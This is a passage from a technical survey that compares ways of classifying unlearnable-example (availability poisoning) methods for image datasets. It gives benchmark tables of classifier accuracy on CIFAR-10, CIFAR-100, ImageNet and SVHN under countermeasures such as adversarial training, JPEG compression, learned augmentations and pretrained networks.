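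Whether a method needs labels is less certain in the May scheme's error-based group. Most of the group's classification methods need them, but Zhang and colleagues mark *Unlearnable Clusters* and Segue, which makes its noise with a generator, as working without them. Training-guided protection includes both kinds of method, so we can't infer from that category whether a method needs labels. A method that works without labels can still depend on the supervision used to train another model. For example, the CLIP version of *Unlearnable Clusters* relies on a network trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs.

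The newer schemes better indicate whether a protector needs a surrogate. Distribution-based methods don't need one, and neither do LSP, AR, OPS and CUDA among the structured shortcuts. Classifying by input guidance groups these methods with EM and REM, which do need one, so the class is little help to a protector without a GPU. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* falls between the two groups because it uses a surrogate that takes very little computation.

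### Predicting weaknesses

All three schemes are much worse at predicting what will defeat a method. The SimCLR tests by Wang and colleagues provide a direct check, because they used the same dataset and network for every kind of noise:

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Deletion test | May 2026 scheme | Accuracy after SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.3 |
| EM | Input | Error-minimising | 89.0 |
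| TAP | Input | Error-maximising | 48.4 |
| OPS | Input | Distribution-based | 86.7 |
| EntF | Latent | Representation-based | 87.5 |
| SEP, final version | Latent | Error-minimising | 37.3 |
| NTGA | Parameter | Error-maximising | 86.9 |
| GUE | Parameter | Error-maximising | 88.8 |

EM and TAP are both guided by the input, while EntF and SEP are both guided by latent features. Error-maximising noise seems a better predictor, but not once NTGA and GUE are included. The noise in both TAP and SEP also probably contains real features of a wrong class, which contrastive learning can pick up even without labels.

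How well a method withstands adversarial training depends more on its surrogate than on what guides the perturbation. EM, REM, SEM and ASR are all input-guided and error-minimising, yet only EM loses nearly all its effect at 4/255 on ResNet-18. Fang and colleagues' classification captures this difference because it groups methods by whether they use a surrogate and, if so, whether the surrogate is trained adversarially.

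Their division of methods by how the surrogate was trained explains the weakness of EM and TAP but is wrong in two other cases. It classes methods without a surrogate as vulnerable, but the larger pixel changes in OPS and CUDA let them withstand adversarial training. It also implies that MI-UE will fail because its surrogate is trained in the ordinary way, yet MI-UE held accuracy to 31.79% at 4/255. Someone protecting data would therefore need to know the size and structure of the noise as well as how the surrogate was trained.

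Methods in different classes also share a weakness against pretrained networks. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* identifies the main cause as noise unlike natural images, which any kind of guidance can produce. As a remedy, *When Priors Backfire* proposes BAIT, which binds the noise to deliberately wrong target labels chosen in stages. Each stage improved protection against pretrained networks. The May scheme lists BAIT as error-minimising, along with the EM noise that pretrained networks largely overcome.

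The August survey avoids the problem by recording robustness separately from its groups. Of the 17 entries under training-guided protection, it labels nine as non-adaptive, seven as resistant to changes in the training process and one as resistant to image transformations, so a method's group is a poor guide to its robustness. Some of the labels are also open to question. The survey lists GUE as resistant to changes in training, although adversarial training at 4/255 largely restores accuracy, and it lists OPS as non-adaptive even though OPS withstands adversarial training.

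### Keeping or replacing the four spaces

The four-space scheme is worth keeping mainly because it identifies the calculation behind a perturbation. From a method's class, a protector can tell that a latent-guided method needs a feature extractor and a target for the features, or that a parameter-guided method needs some account of how training changes the weights. The scheme can also represent mixed objectives such as TUE's, whose two terms protect against different kinds of training. The May scheme labels the whole method error-minimising, which hides that division.

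The parameter class gives the strongest reason to replace this classification. Only GUE remains of the five methods that Li and colleagues put there, and their list omits the older methods that fit best, such as gradient alignment and *MetaPoison*. The input class, by contrast, becomes so large that it includes both a one-pixel pattern found without a network and REM noise that takes nearly a day to make. The May scheme, which separates out gradient-free methods, would be more useful to someone choosing a method for a large photo collection.

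Neither newer scheme fully replaces classification by guidance, however. The May scheme has no category for GUE's comparison of losses before and after training, and the August scheme groups that comparison with PUE's random weight noise and EntF's feature distances. It seems better to keep guidance as one property of a method and record the surrogate's training and the perturbation's type and size separately. REM and SEM would then share EM's input guidance but differ in using an adversarially trained surrogate.

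## How the classes compare under the same tests

Most of the accuracies so far come from papers that introduce a method, each with its own test conditions. A fair comparison of the classes requires testing every method with the same data, networks and training procedure. Five papers from 2026 come close to this, each covering five to thirteen methods.

### Six methods on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues protected CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes with six kinds of noise, using the default settings from the original papers. They then trained ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, with ordinary augmentation. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for two of the networks, with guidance according to the deletion test:

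| Noise | Guidance | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.50 | 77.57 | 70.86 | 45.53 | 63.42 | 37.52 |
| EM, sample-wise | Input | 20.61 | 25.37 | 9.07 | 20.25 | 17.70 | 19.42 |
| EM, class-wise | Input | 13.27 | 23.41 | 3.84 | 13.00 | 47.26 | 29.64 |
| TAP | Input | 9.10 | 35.13 | 7.05 | 20.41 | 6.38 | 17.80 |
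| PUE | Input | 10.02 | about 75 | 2.52 | 23.72 | 14.52 | 16.90 |
| OPS | Input | 32.88 | 22.93 | 14.02 | 29.12 | 56.86 | 30.14 |
| TUE | Hybrid | 10.07 | 35.09 | 1.00 | 31.52 | 56.16 | 31.46 |

The protection some methods give depends heavily on the dataset. TUE lowers ResNet-18's accuracy to chance level on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but by only seven points on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues list the two CIFAR sets as the largest datasets for TUE, so its default settings may not suit larger images. TAP is the only method that keeps ResNet-18's accuracy below 10% on all three datasets.

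The ImageNet results also depend on the amount of training data. When Wang and colleagues introduced PUE, ResNet-18 reached 4.84% on ImageNet data with class-wise EM, about a tenth of the figure here. Zhang and colleagues used only 20% of the ImageNet pictures to save time, and they found that class-wise EM needs enough altered pictures to work. PUE depended less on the number of pictures. With OPS, the network learned more about clean pictures as the number of protected ones grew, because random cropping easily weakens a change to one or two pixels in a large picture. Wang and colleagues also used random crops instead of the usual centre crops for ImageNet, and OPS protected worst there too.

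Switching from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 changed no result by more than four points. The perturbations were much less effective against ViT-Tiny, although its lower accuracy on clean data partly hides this. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 kept a tenth of its clean accuracy under TAP, while ViT-Tiny kept almost half. On CIFAR-10, PUE lowered ViT-Tiny's accuracy by only about two points. OPS, however, protected CIFAR-10 better against ViT-Tiny than against ResNet-18.

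Augmentation explains part of ViT-Tiny's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without it, augmentation helped the network keep high clean accuracy after training on protected data. They call TAP intrinsically ineffective against ViT-Tiny because TAP did poorly even without augmentation. That seems too strong, since TAP still lowered the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 42 points with augmentation.

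A small amount of clean data can reverse the ranking. Zhang and colleagues protected 90% of the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class and left 10% clean. ResNet-18 then reached an accuracy of 74.59% with sample-wise EM, 81.59% with TUE and 82.76% with PUE. TUE and PUE, which had reduced accuracy to 10% on fully protected data, now gave weaker protection than EM. In other papers, training on 5,000 clean pictures alone gave between 69% and 81%, so the protected pictures did little to stop the network from learning from the clean ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes this as a fundamental property of unlearnable data.

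### Twelve methods against seven countermeasures

The trainers in these tests did nothing special to remove the noise, but Wang and colleagues compared DUNE with twelve earlier methods under seven countermeasures: adversarial training, projection, greyscale conversion, JPEG compression, COIN, adversarial augmentation and ECLIPSE. Adversarial augmentation trains on the augmented versions of a picture that are hardest for the network to classify, and ECLIPSE cleans pictures with a diffusion model.

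Each accuracy in the table is the average of three ResNet-18 training runs on CIFAR-10, rounded to the nearest whole per cent. The table leaves out URP, which had the worst average of the twelve methods. It lists Deep Hiding and the final version of SEP as latent-guided.

| Noise | Guidance | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Adversarial augmentation | Projection | Greyscale | JPEG | ECLIPSE | COIN |
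|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Input | 18 | 70 | 82 | 64 | 89 | 79 | 82 | 19 |
| TAP | Input | 31 | 83 | 66 | 46 | 21 | 81 | 86 | 78 |
| REM | Input | 26 | 59 | 43 | 30 | 66 | 81 | 82 | 32 |
| SEM | Input | 16 | 32 | 39 | 16 | 32 | 82 | 86 | 24 |
| LSP | Input | 23 | 81 | 86 | 90 | 68 | 80 | 85 | 25 |
| AR | Input | 12 | 84 | 46 | 29 | 39 | 81 | 87 | 34 |
| OPS | Input | 25 | 40 | 47 | 89 | 27 | 81 | 61 | 79 |
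| CUDA | Input | 25 | 49 | 41 | 29 | 23 | 43 | 34 | 72 |
| SEP | Latent | 9 | 63 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 81 | 83 | 48 |
| Deep Hiding | Latent | 10 | 49 | 46 | 83 | 14 | 81 | 87 | 24 |
| GUE | Parameter | 12 | 77 | 31 | 88 | 90 | 79 | 86 | 19 |
| DUNE | Input | 13 | 25 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 29 | 57 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues rank the methods by their average over all eight columns. DUNE has the lowest average at 23.29%, followed by CUDA at 39.58%, SEM at 40.90% and SEP at 41.10%. Across ResNet-18 and VGG-19, DUNE's average is 14.95 to 50.82 points lower than those of the earlier methods.

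For a protector, the highest accuracy in each row matters more than the average, because a trainer can try several countermeasures and keep the best model. Most of the methods differ little by that measure. For eleven of the twelve earlier methods, at least one countermeasure brought accuracy above 82%. The highest accuracy was 72% for CUDA, the remaining earlier method, and 57% for DUNE. Networks trained on clean pictures reach between 80% and 90% under the same countermeasures. CUDA and DUNE also change the pictures more than most of the other methods, as described earlier.

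DUNE's lead was smaller on 100 ImageNet classes, where Wang and colleagues compared it with four earlier methods. Adversarial augmentation raised accuracy on DUNE data to 49.22%, slightly below the 49.80% to 53.40% for the other methods. JPEG compression raised it only to 7.93%. Without any countermeasure, EM protected the images better than DUNE did, holding accuracy to 2.80% compared with DUNE's 6.78%.

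Some of the averages come from training runs with very different results. Under adversarial augmentation, the standard deviation across three runs was 18 points on OPS data and almost 17 on GUE data, so the order of methods in that column is uncertain.

### Compression and the surrogate

The greyscale and JPEG tests come from *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), where Liu, Zhao and Larson used simple image compression to counter perturbations. They linked each perturbation's weakness to the surrogate model used to make it. Greyscale conversion mainly removes broad colour patterns, while JPEG compression removes fine detail.

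The DUNE comparison supports this link in part. EM and GUE both train their surrogate while they make the noise, and greyscale conversion restores accuracy to about 90% for both. TAP and SEP use surrogates already trained on clean images. Greyscale conversion does not improve accuracy against either, but JPEG compression raises it to 81%, possibly because a network early in training responds mostly to broad colour differences, while a trained one also responds to fine texture.

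Greyscale conversion has opposite effects on EM and TAP, which are both input-guided, but similar effects on EM and GUE, which is parameter-guided. How the surrogate was trained predicts the effect of greyscale conversion better than what guides the perturbation.

The link is weaker for other methods. REM and SEM both train their surrogates adversarially alongside the noise, yet greyscale conversion gives 66% for one and 32% for the other. The methods without a surrogate range from 23% for CUDA to 68% for LSP. JPEG compression hardly distinguishes the earlier methods, giving between 79% and 82% for all of them except CUDA.

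### Learned and fixed augmentations

A trainer who doesn't know which noise a dataset contains could try to learn a suitable countermeasure from the data. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) tested this with a framework called GAA. GAA trains a network on the protected pictures so that it relies on the shortcut. It then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 standard image operations that raise this network's loss without changing the pictures' content too much. A combination that raises the loss has probably damaged the shortcut.

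Dang and colleagues compared GAA with random choices from the same operations and with UEraser, the adversarial augmentation method from 2023 that also appears in the DUNE comparison. UEraser uses a small, fixed set of operations. All three used the same two-phase training procedure. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the DUNE results for UEraser in the last column:

| Noise | GAA, learned on EM data (%) | Random choice (%) | UEraser (%) | UEraser in the DUNE tests (%) |
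|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 80.00 | 77.29 | 83.88 | 82.08 |
| SEP | 78.06 | 70.76 | 89.74 | 22.79 |
| AR | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 | 45.83 |
| NTGA | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 | – |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34 | 90.44 | 89.66 | – |

UEraser's fixed set beat the learned one in every case. Learning helped most when GAA was trained on the same kind of noise it was later used to remove. A version learned on NTGA data raised accuracy on NTGA data from 54.95% to 85.88%, which is better than random choice but still below UEraser. The order of operations also matters for UEraser, since a poor order gave only 69.24% accuracy on EM data.

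Dang and colleagues suggest that GAA transfers best to linearly separable noise, such as EM's. AR is consistent with this because a linear model cannot separate its perturbations, but the other evidence is weak. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's linear model had classified 99.79% of NTGA pictures correctly, yet Dang and colleagues count NTGA's noise as less separable. Their main example of good transfer is TAP, but its published accuracies for GAA and random choice on ResNet-18 are identical to those for EM. This could be a copying error, so the table omits TAP.

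The most striking difference is between the last two columns. With UEraser on SEP data from the same dataset, ResNet-18 learned almost nothing in Wang and colleagues' paper but reached nearly 90% in Dang and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues trained for 80 epochs, while Dang and colleagues trained for 200 and used the hardest augmented images for the first 50. The longer training is a likely explanation. If so, SEP's good average in the DUNE comparison is partly due to the shorter training.

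Shared code removes some of these differences. *APBench* (2024), a benchmark by Qin, Gao and colleagues, collects availability attacks and countermeasures. Dang and colleagues used its UEraser augmentations with their own training schedule, so their accuracies differ from those in the UEraser paper. Researchers would need to share the training schedule as well as the code to make results comparable.

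### Pretrained networks with frozen layers

Many trainers start from a pretrained network and keep some of its layers fixed. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang and colleagues tested what this does to existing methods. They loaded ImageNet weights into ResNet-18, froze different combinations of its four blocks and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives clean test accuracy for four of their five methods:

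| Frozen blocks | Clean pictures (%) | EM (%) | REM (%) | AR (%) | NTGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 18.47 | 17.25 | 13.91 | 11.83 |
| First | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.38 | 33.61 | 29.34 |
| Second | 95.37 | 49.74 | 29.91 | 14.59 | 24.55 |
| First and second | 90.54 | 64.93 | 45.76 | 79.27 | 67.12 |
| Third and fourth | 93.42 | 43.15 | 24.83 | 12.41 | 14.57 |

The first row appears to describe networks trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues discuss it that way, and a fully trainable pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% on EM data in *When Priors Backfire*. The rise from the first row to the others therefore reflects both pretraining and freezing.

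Freezing the early blocks weakens AR's protection. Freezing the last two leaves it intact, even though the whole network starts from pretrained weights. Small filters near the input have to detect AR's rule, and they cannot adapt to it when frozen. With EM, accuracy exceeds 40% whichever blocks Wang and colleagues freeze, so the pretrained weights probably matter more than freezing does.

Of the four methods in the table, REM remains the most effective when the first two blocks are frozen, although it is input-guided like EM and AR. NTGA, the only parameter-guided method, falls between EM and AR in that row. But NTGA's accuracy of 11.83% without frozen blocks is far below the roughly 33% to 41% that other researchers measured on ResNet-18, so the noise or the training must have differed.

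### BAIT: patterns that override the picture

Training with frozen layers is a special case. *When Priors Backfire* (Li et al.) considers a trainer who starts from ImageNet weights and updates every layer.

EM noise supports the same label as the picture's content. When a pretrained surrogate already recognises a frog, its loss is low and the noise has little to do. BAIT makes the noise compete with the content. The protector uses one pattern per class, puts the pattern of class *j* on a picture of another class *i*, and asks the surrogate to predict *j*:

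$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x^{i}+\delta^{j};\theta),\,y^{j})\big],\qquad i\neq j$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x^{i}+\delta^{i};\theta),\,y^{i})\big]$$

For example, the loss is small only if the surrogate labels a frog image with the ship pattern as "ship", which requires the pattern to outweigh all the frog features the surrogate has learned. The protector still releases the frog image with the frog pattern and the label "frog". A network trained on these images can then rely on the pattern alone, and it fails on clean frog images.

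Each round of the calculation has three steps:

1. The protector copies the pretrained surrogate and trains the copy for a few updates on correctly paired patterns and labels.
2. It places patterns on pictures of other classes and changes the patterns to lower the copy's loss for the wrong labels, within the usual budget of 8/255.
3. It updates the original surrogate on correctly paired pictures with the new patterns.

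The wrong labels get harder over time. The protector first uses the wrong class with the highest score, which the surrogate most easily confuses with the correct one. The protector then picks wrong classes at random, and finally uses the class with the lowest score.

BAIT is input-guided under the deletion test because its patterns lower the task loss on an altered picture. The simulated updates in the first step determine which weights the protector uses to measure that loss.

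Li and colleagues compared BAIT with six earlier methods on fully trainable pretrained networks. This comparison is useful because it includes every class of guidance. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent:

| Noise | Guidance | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 86.48 | 88.39 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
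| EM | Input | 61.82 | 57.54 | 80.90 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| REM | Input | 74.46 | 85.06 | 63.32 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| LSP | Input | 54.20 | 65.00 | 55.63 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| 14A | Latent | 65.70 | 72.81 | 50.80 | 33.67 | 81.47 |
| GUE | Parameter | 23.17 | 71.42 | 45.77 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| TUE | Hybrid | 82.72 | 85.68 | 87.67 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| BAIT | Input | 14.40 | 14.82 | 22.14 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

BAIT protects best in every column. Li and colleagues say that it reduces accuracy to chance level, which is nearly true for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the four networks they tested reached accuracies of between 20.77% and 28.02%.

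No class consistently comes second; which one does depends on the network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the parameter-guided GUE holds ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.17% but loses most of its effect with ResNet-50. The latent-guided 14A is the best of the earlier methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 but the worst on SVHN. TUE barely affects any of these networks on CIFAR-10 but more than halves ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN.

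### Why these are not yet differences between classes

Apart from input guidance, each class has too few methods in these tests to judge the class as a whole. Of the six methods Zhang and colleagues tested, five are input-guided and one is a hybrid. The other hybrid, UGE, appears in none of the five comparisons. The DUNE comparison includes no hybrid and only one parameter-guided method, GUE, so we can't tell whether GUE's results are due to parameter guidance or to some other feature of the method.

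The differences within the input class are also larger than those between classes. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues' input-guided methods range from 6.38% to 56.86%, and the hybrid TUE falls inside that range. Among the earlier input-guided methods in the DUNE table, average accuracy ranges from 39.58% for CUDA to 67.02% for LSP, with SEP, Deep Hiding and GUE in between.

Methods also differ in how they limit changes to a picture. EM, SEP and SEM limit the largest change to any pixel value, LSP and AR limit the total size of the change, and OPS limits the number of changed pixels. CUDA has none of these limits. When *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* clipped CUDA's changes to 8 colour levels, nearly all the protection disappeared. Without a common limit, a method can therefore do better in a comparison because it makes larger changes.

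Results can also depend on whether the perturbations are class-wise or sample-wise. Zhang and colleagues tested PUE and OPS with class-wise patterns but TAP and TUE with sample-wise ones. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 47.26% with class-wise EM and 17.70% with sample-wise EM, although both versions used the same guidance.

Results for a single method vary widely between papers. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on TAP data was 7.25% in the original paper, 9.10% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 31.41% in the DUNE comparison. A ten-point gap between two classes would mean little if the choice of training procedure can shift one method's result by more than twenty points.

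A fair test would change only what guides the perturbation and keep the budget, the surrogate, the number of steps and the class-wise or sample-wise design fixed. Chen and colleagues' tests of SEP come closest. With the same checkpoints and budget, replacing the task loss with a feature distance lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Using 30 checkpoints instead of one finished network lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 21 points. Here, at least, the choice of surrogates mattered much more than the switch from input to latent guidance.

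### Gains and costs by class

The table uses the classes from the deletion test and splits the input-guided class by whether the protector needs a deep surrogate. Percentages are clean test accuracies, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 unless noted otherwise, and lower values mean stronger protection. They come from different papers and show the range within a class, not a ranking. A dash means that the comparisons described here include no result for that cell or for a method within it.

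| Property | Input, deep surrogate | Input, no deep surrogate | Latent | Parameter | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Needed | Needed | Needed for EntF and MI-UE, not for Unlearnable Clusters or 14A | Needed; a trained GUE generator works without them | Needed |
| Surrogate | One network or several checkpoints; TAP also needs clean training data | None, or a linear model for PIL | A feature extractor, often pretrained | A network, or a formula for a very wide one in NTGA | TUE: a contrastive network; UGE: the authorised network, a second network and CLIP |
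| Computation for CIFAR-10 | EM 0.4 hours, REM 22.6 hours, PUE about 40 GPU hours | LSP 2.5 seconds, PIL 40.5 seconds, AR over 4 hours | MI-UE 3.6 hours | NTGA about 5 hours | TUE 8.5 hours; UGE – |
| Transfer to other networks | EM 19–29% on three convolutional networks; PUE about 75% on ViT-Tiny | AR 20% on a vision transformer | MI-UE 16% on a vision transformer | GUE 13–15% and gradient alignment 48–55%, each on four other networks | TUE 10% on DenseNet-121 and 35% on ViT-Tiny; UGE 26% on a plain convolutional network |
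| Adversarial training at 4/255 | EM 89%, SEM 32%, ASR 23% | At 8/255: LSP 86%, OPS 12% | EntF 78%, MI-UE 32% | GUE 77% | TUE 89%; UGE – |
| Processing (JPEG, DUNE tests) | EM 79%, SEM 82%, DUNE 29% | LSP 80%, CUDA 43% | SEP 81%, Deep Hiding 81% | GUE 79% | – |
| Pretraining, all layers trainable | EM 62%, REM 74%, BAIT 14% | LSP 54% | 14A 66% | GUE 23%, but 71% on ResNet-50 | TUE 83%; UGE – |
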